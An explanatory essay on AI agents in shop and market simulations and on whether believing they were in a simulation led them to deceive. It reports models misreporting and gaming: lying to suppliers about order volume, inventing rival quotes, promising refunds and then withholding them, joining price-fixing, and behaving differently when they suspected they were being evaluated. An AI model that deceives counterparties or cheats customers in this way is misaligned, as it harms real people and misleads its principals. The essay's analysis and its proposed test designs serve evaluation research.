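Claude Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers in early 2026, according to Claude World's summary of Andon Labs' findings. The model got a 40% price cut from one supplier by claiming that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you". It had also been buying from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. The model also cited rival quotes of $0.50 to $0.80 for chips, but those quotes appear nowhere in the simulation's data.

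The model also treated customers badly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how it agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar, then didn't pay on the grounds that "every dollar matters". In its end-of-year review, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that it made a profit of $8,017.59, a record at the time.

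Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5's reasoning that it could "reasonably skip" a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". The payment was a refund for a defective item, according to AI Engineer (2026), which summarises a talk by Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs. The quotation does not show whether the model withheld the money. Fable 5 also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price.

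The model still refused some misconduct in the simulation, including insurance fraud that Andon Labs tried to make it commit. It also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a price-fixing deal that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect rather than the most harmful.

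In July, Claude Opus 5 made a record profit of $11,182 in the Arena, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented competitors' quotes, broke 11 truces with rivals and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. Judging how many customers the model cheated would also require the number of valid refund claims.

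### Did the belief cause the lies?

The simulator records every order and quote, so there is no doubt that models made false statements to suppliers. In the transcripts, some models also wrote about being in a simulation. The claim that this belief made them lie is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed.

Opus 4.6 indicated that it knew about the simulation, but it gave money as its reason for keeping the refund. An agent told to maximise its balance might have done the same to a customer it thought was real. Claude Opus 4.8 shows more clearly that awareness of a simulation isn't enough to make a model lie. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this model was often aware of the simulation, yet the company found no deception by it, only price-fixing.

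A model can also suspect a simulation without mentioning it. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 says that awareness of being evaluated is significant and "not always verbalized". A transcript with no mention of a simulation therefore doesn't show that the model thought its customers were real.

Good behaviour is hard to interpret for the same reason. Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it before joining one price-fixing scheme, and turned down a different scheme as risky and "probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused to collude because "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". Both refusals look the same in a score, but an agent that behaves well because the simulation might punish it may behave differently in a real shop where it expects no punishment.

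### Sarah from Andon Labs

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service store with real customers in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The model went by the name Claudius, and Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves.

On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs. No such person existed. When a real Andon Labs employee said so, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the television family the Simpsons.

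The next morning, Claudius promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff replied that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day, and its notes described a meeting, also invented, in which security said somebody had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. Claudius gave staff this explanation and went back to normal.

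Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode, but it notes that parts of the setup were deceptive. Claudius believed it was using email when it was using Slack, and Andon Labs played the wholesalers without telling it. Suspicion of the wholesalers would have been reasonable, but the customers and the person who corrected Claudius about Sarah were real. An agent should therefore judge separately whether each party is real, since one staged supplier is little reason to doubt everyone else.

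Claudius should have looked for Sarah's messages before relying on them. An agent's memory of a conversation is weak evidence if the message log has no trace of it, and a denial from the person's supposed employer is strong evidence against it. The dispute about Sarah did little harm, but for a time Claudius also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up, and an error like that can cost a real customer money.

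### Records and procedures in the second phase

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes how Claudius was moved to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius also got a system for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders, and a new procedure required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic counts such procedures among its most effective changes. Weeks with losses largely disappeared.

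An agent can check a remembered conversation against records of this kind. The second report mentions no other invented person like Sarah, but Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together, so nobody can say which change would explain this.

Claudius remained easy to fool about how many people supported a claim. During a vote on a name for a new AI chief executive, one employee said that their entire part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After further confusion, it announced that a staff member named Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, and the organisers had to step in. The employee's claim had the same effect as creating Sybil identities, but required no extra accounts. Claudius could have asked each supposed voter to send a message.

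The AI chief executive that Anthropic later added was a weak safeguard. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, shared many of its blind spots, and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. An agent seeking a second opinion on whether somebody exists should consult a person or a record.

### Real systems taken for simulated ones

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents, in security tests rather than markets, in which Claude models entered real outside systems after their instructions said they were in a simulation. Anthropic found that the models tended to discount or misread evidence that the systems were real. It withdrew its July claim that the models acted this way because they believed the systems were simulated, and suggested that training largely in simulated settings may bias models towards concluding that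 they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

### Who pays for each mistake

An agent that mistakes a real party for a fake one can harm someone who never agreed to the risk. The threshold for trading leaves out that person's loss. It accounts for the money the principal loses when the agent mistakes a fake party for a real one, a risk the principal took by choosing to use the agent.

Suppose a customer is owed $20 for broken headphones, and the agent suspects that the customer isn't real.

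| Situation | The agent pays | The agent promises to pay, then doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Real market, honest customer | The principal settles a debt | A person loses $20 |
| Real market, fraudulent claim | The principal loses $20 | The principal keeps $20 |
| Simulated market | No real money moves | No real money moves |

Fable 5's argument relies on the bottom row, where cheating harms nobody but also earns no real money. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that it is in a simulation, and is right to be that sure. Of every 1,000 customers it meets in such cases, 50 are real. If it withholds $20 from each customer, its principals gain $1,000, all of it from the 50 real people.

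The agent has a good reason to keep the money only if the market is real and the claim is fraudulent. It can handle such a claim openly, by asking for a photo of the broken headphones or by refusing the refund and saying why. An honest customer who is refused can then complain to the principal or the card company, but one who is falsely promised a refund may wait until it is too late.

An agent that is unsure whether a counterparty is real should therefore keep telling the truth, keep its promises and pay what its principal owes. It doesn't have to trust the counterparty, and can still withhold its maximum price, insist on escrow or walk away.

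An agent can do harm by acting on an assumption that is probably right. In Project Deal, only one of the four markets was binding, so an agent that assumed its deals didn't count would have been right in three markets and would have cheated a colleague in the fourth. Anthropic also warns that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons. If many shops use the same model, one misleading clue could make thousands of them stop paying refunds at once.

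The strongest objection is that a lie in a game isn't dishonest. People bluff in the board game Diplomacy and remain honest friends. A company might simulate a market to learn what a ruthless competitor would do, and an agent that refused to bluff would keep it from finding out. In that case the bottom row of the table is incomplete, because it leaves out what the principal loses when the agent is honest.

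The objection justifies an exception when the principal says that the other parties are simulated and asks the agent to play a dishonest trader. The agent's own guess that they are simulated isn't enough, because an agent that stands to gain from dishonesty has a motive to guess that way. An instruction to do whatever it takes isn't enough either, because the owner of a real shop might say the same. The security incidents show that even an explicit statement can be wrong, so the agent should stop and ask when it finds evidence of real people. This will sometimes interrupt a harmless simulation, but the principal can restart it.

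Honest agents may also be more gullible. Opus 4.8, the more honest model, sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". But Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 got poor results because its long reasoning at the highest effort setting forced it to compress its memory more often. It did much better at a lower setting.

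### Testing an agent when everyone is simulated

The Brier score suits questions about shared ownership, but it doesn't work for judging whether a party is simulated. In a simulated market every party is simulated, so an agent that always answers "100% simulated" gets a perfect score. Training on that score would strengthen a habit that is dangerous in a real shop.

Making the simulation more convincing helps only partly. Anthropic points out that a model has good grounds to conclude it is in a simulation if supposedly human messages read as if a language model wrote them. But messages in real markets are starting to read that way too. If all simulated customers and half of real ones write like a language model, and a customer is initially equally likely to be simulated or real, one who writes that way still has a one in three chance of being real.

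A test should therefore score what the agent does while it is unsure whether the customer is real. The headphones refund could appear in three versions, with clues that suggest a real customer, a simulated one or neither. If the agent pays 95% of valid refunds in the first version and 60% in the second, the 35-point gap measures how much its honesty depends on believing the customer is real. An agent that pays 60% in every version is failing for some other reason. Some of the claims should be fraudulent, so that an agent can't do well by paying everybody, and in some runs customers should have no way to report the agent.

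The comparison doesn't require the agent to state its suspicions. This matters because an agent may not state them, and because suspicion doesn't determine what the agent does next. In *AI pulls back the curtain*, Nadeau collects cases in which models said they were probably in a test, and finds no fixed rule for what they did afterwards.

A capable agent might recognize all three versions as tests and behave equally well in each because it expects to be graded, so some tests need real people. Petersson told PYMNTS that models behave "very differently in real life compared to in simulation" (*AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*). Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of a San Francisco store and a Stockholm café, and according to AI Engineer, the agents at both posted jobs, interviewed candidates and hired people.

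A cheaper design would place 50 volunteers among 1,000 simulated customers, with the testers holding enough money to repay anyone the agent cheats. With both kinds of customer present, the testers could score the agent's estimates of how likely each customer is to be real, as well as its conduct. They could also truthfully tell the agent beforehand that some of its customers are real.
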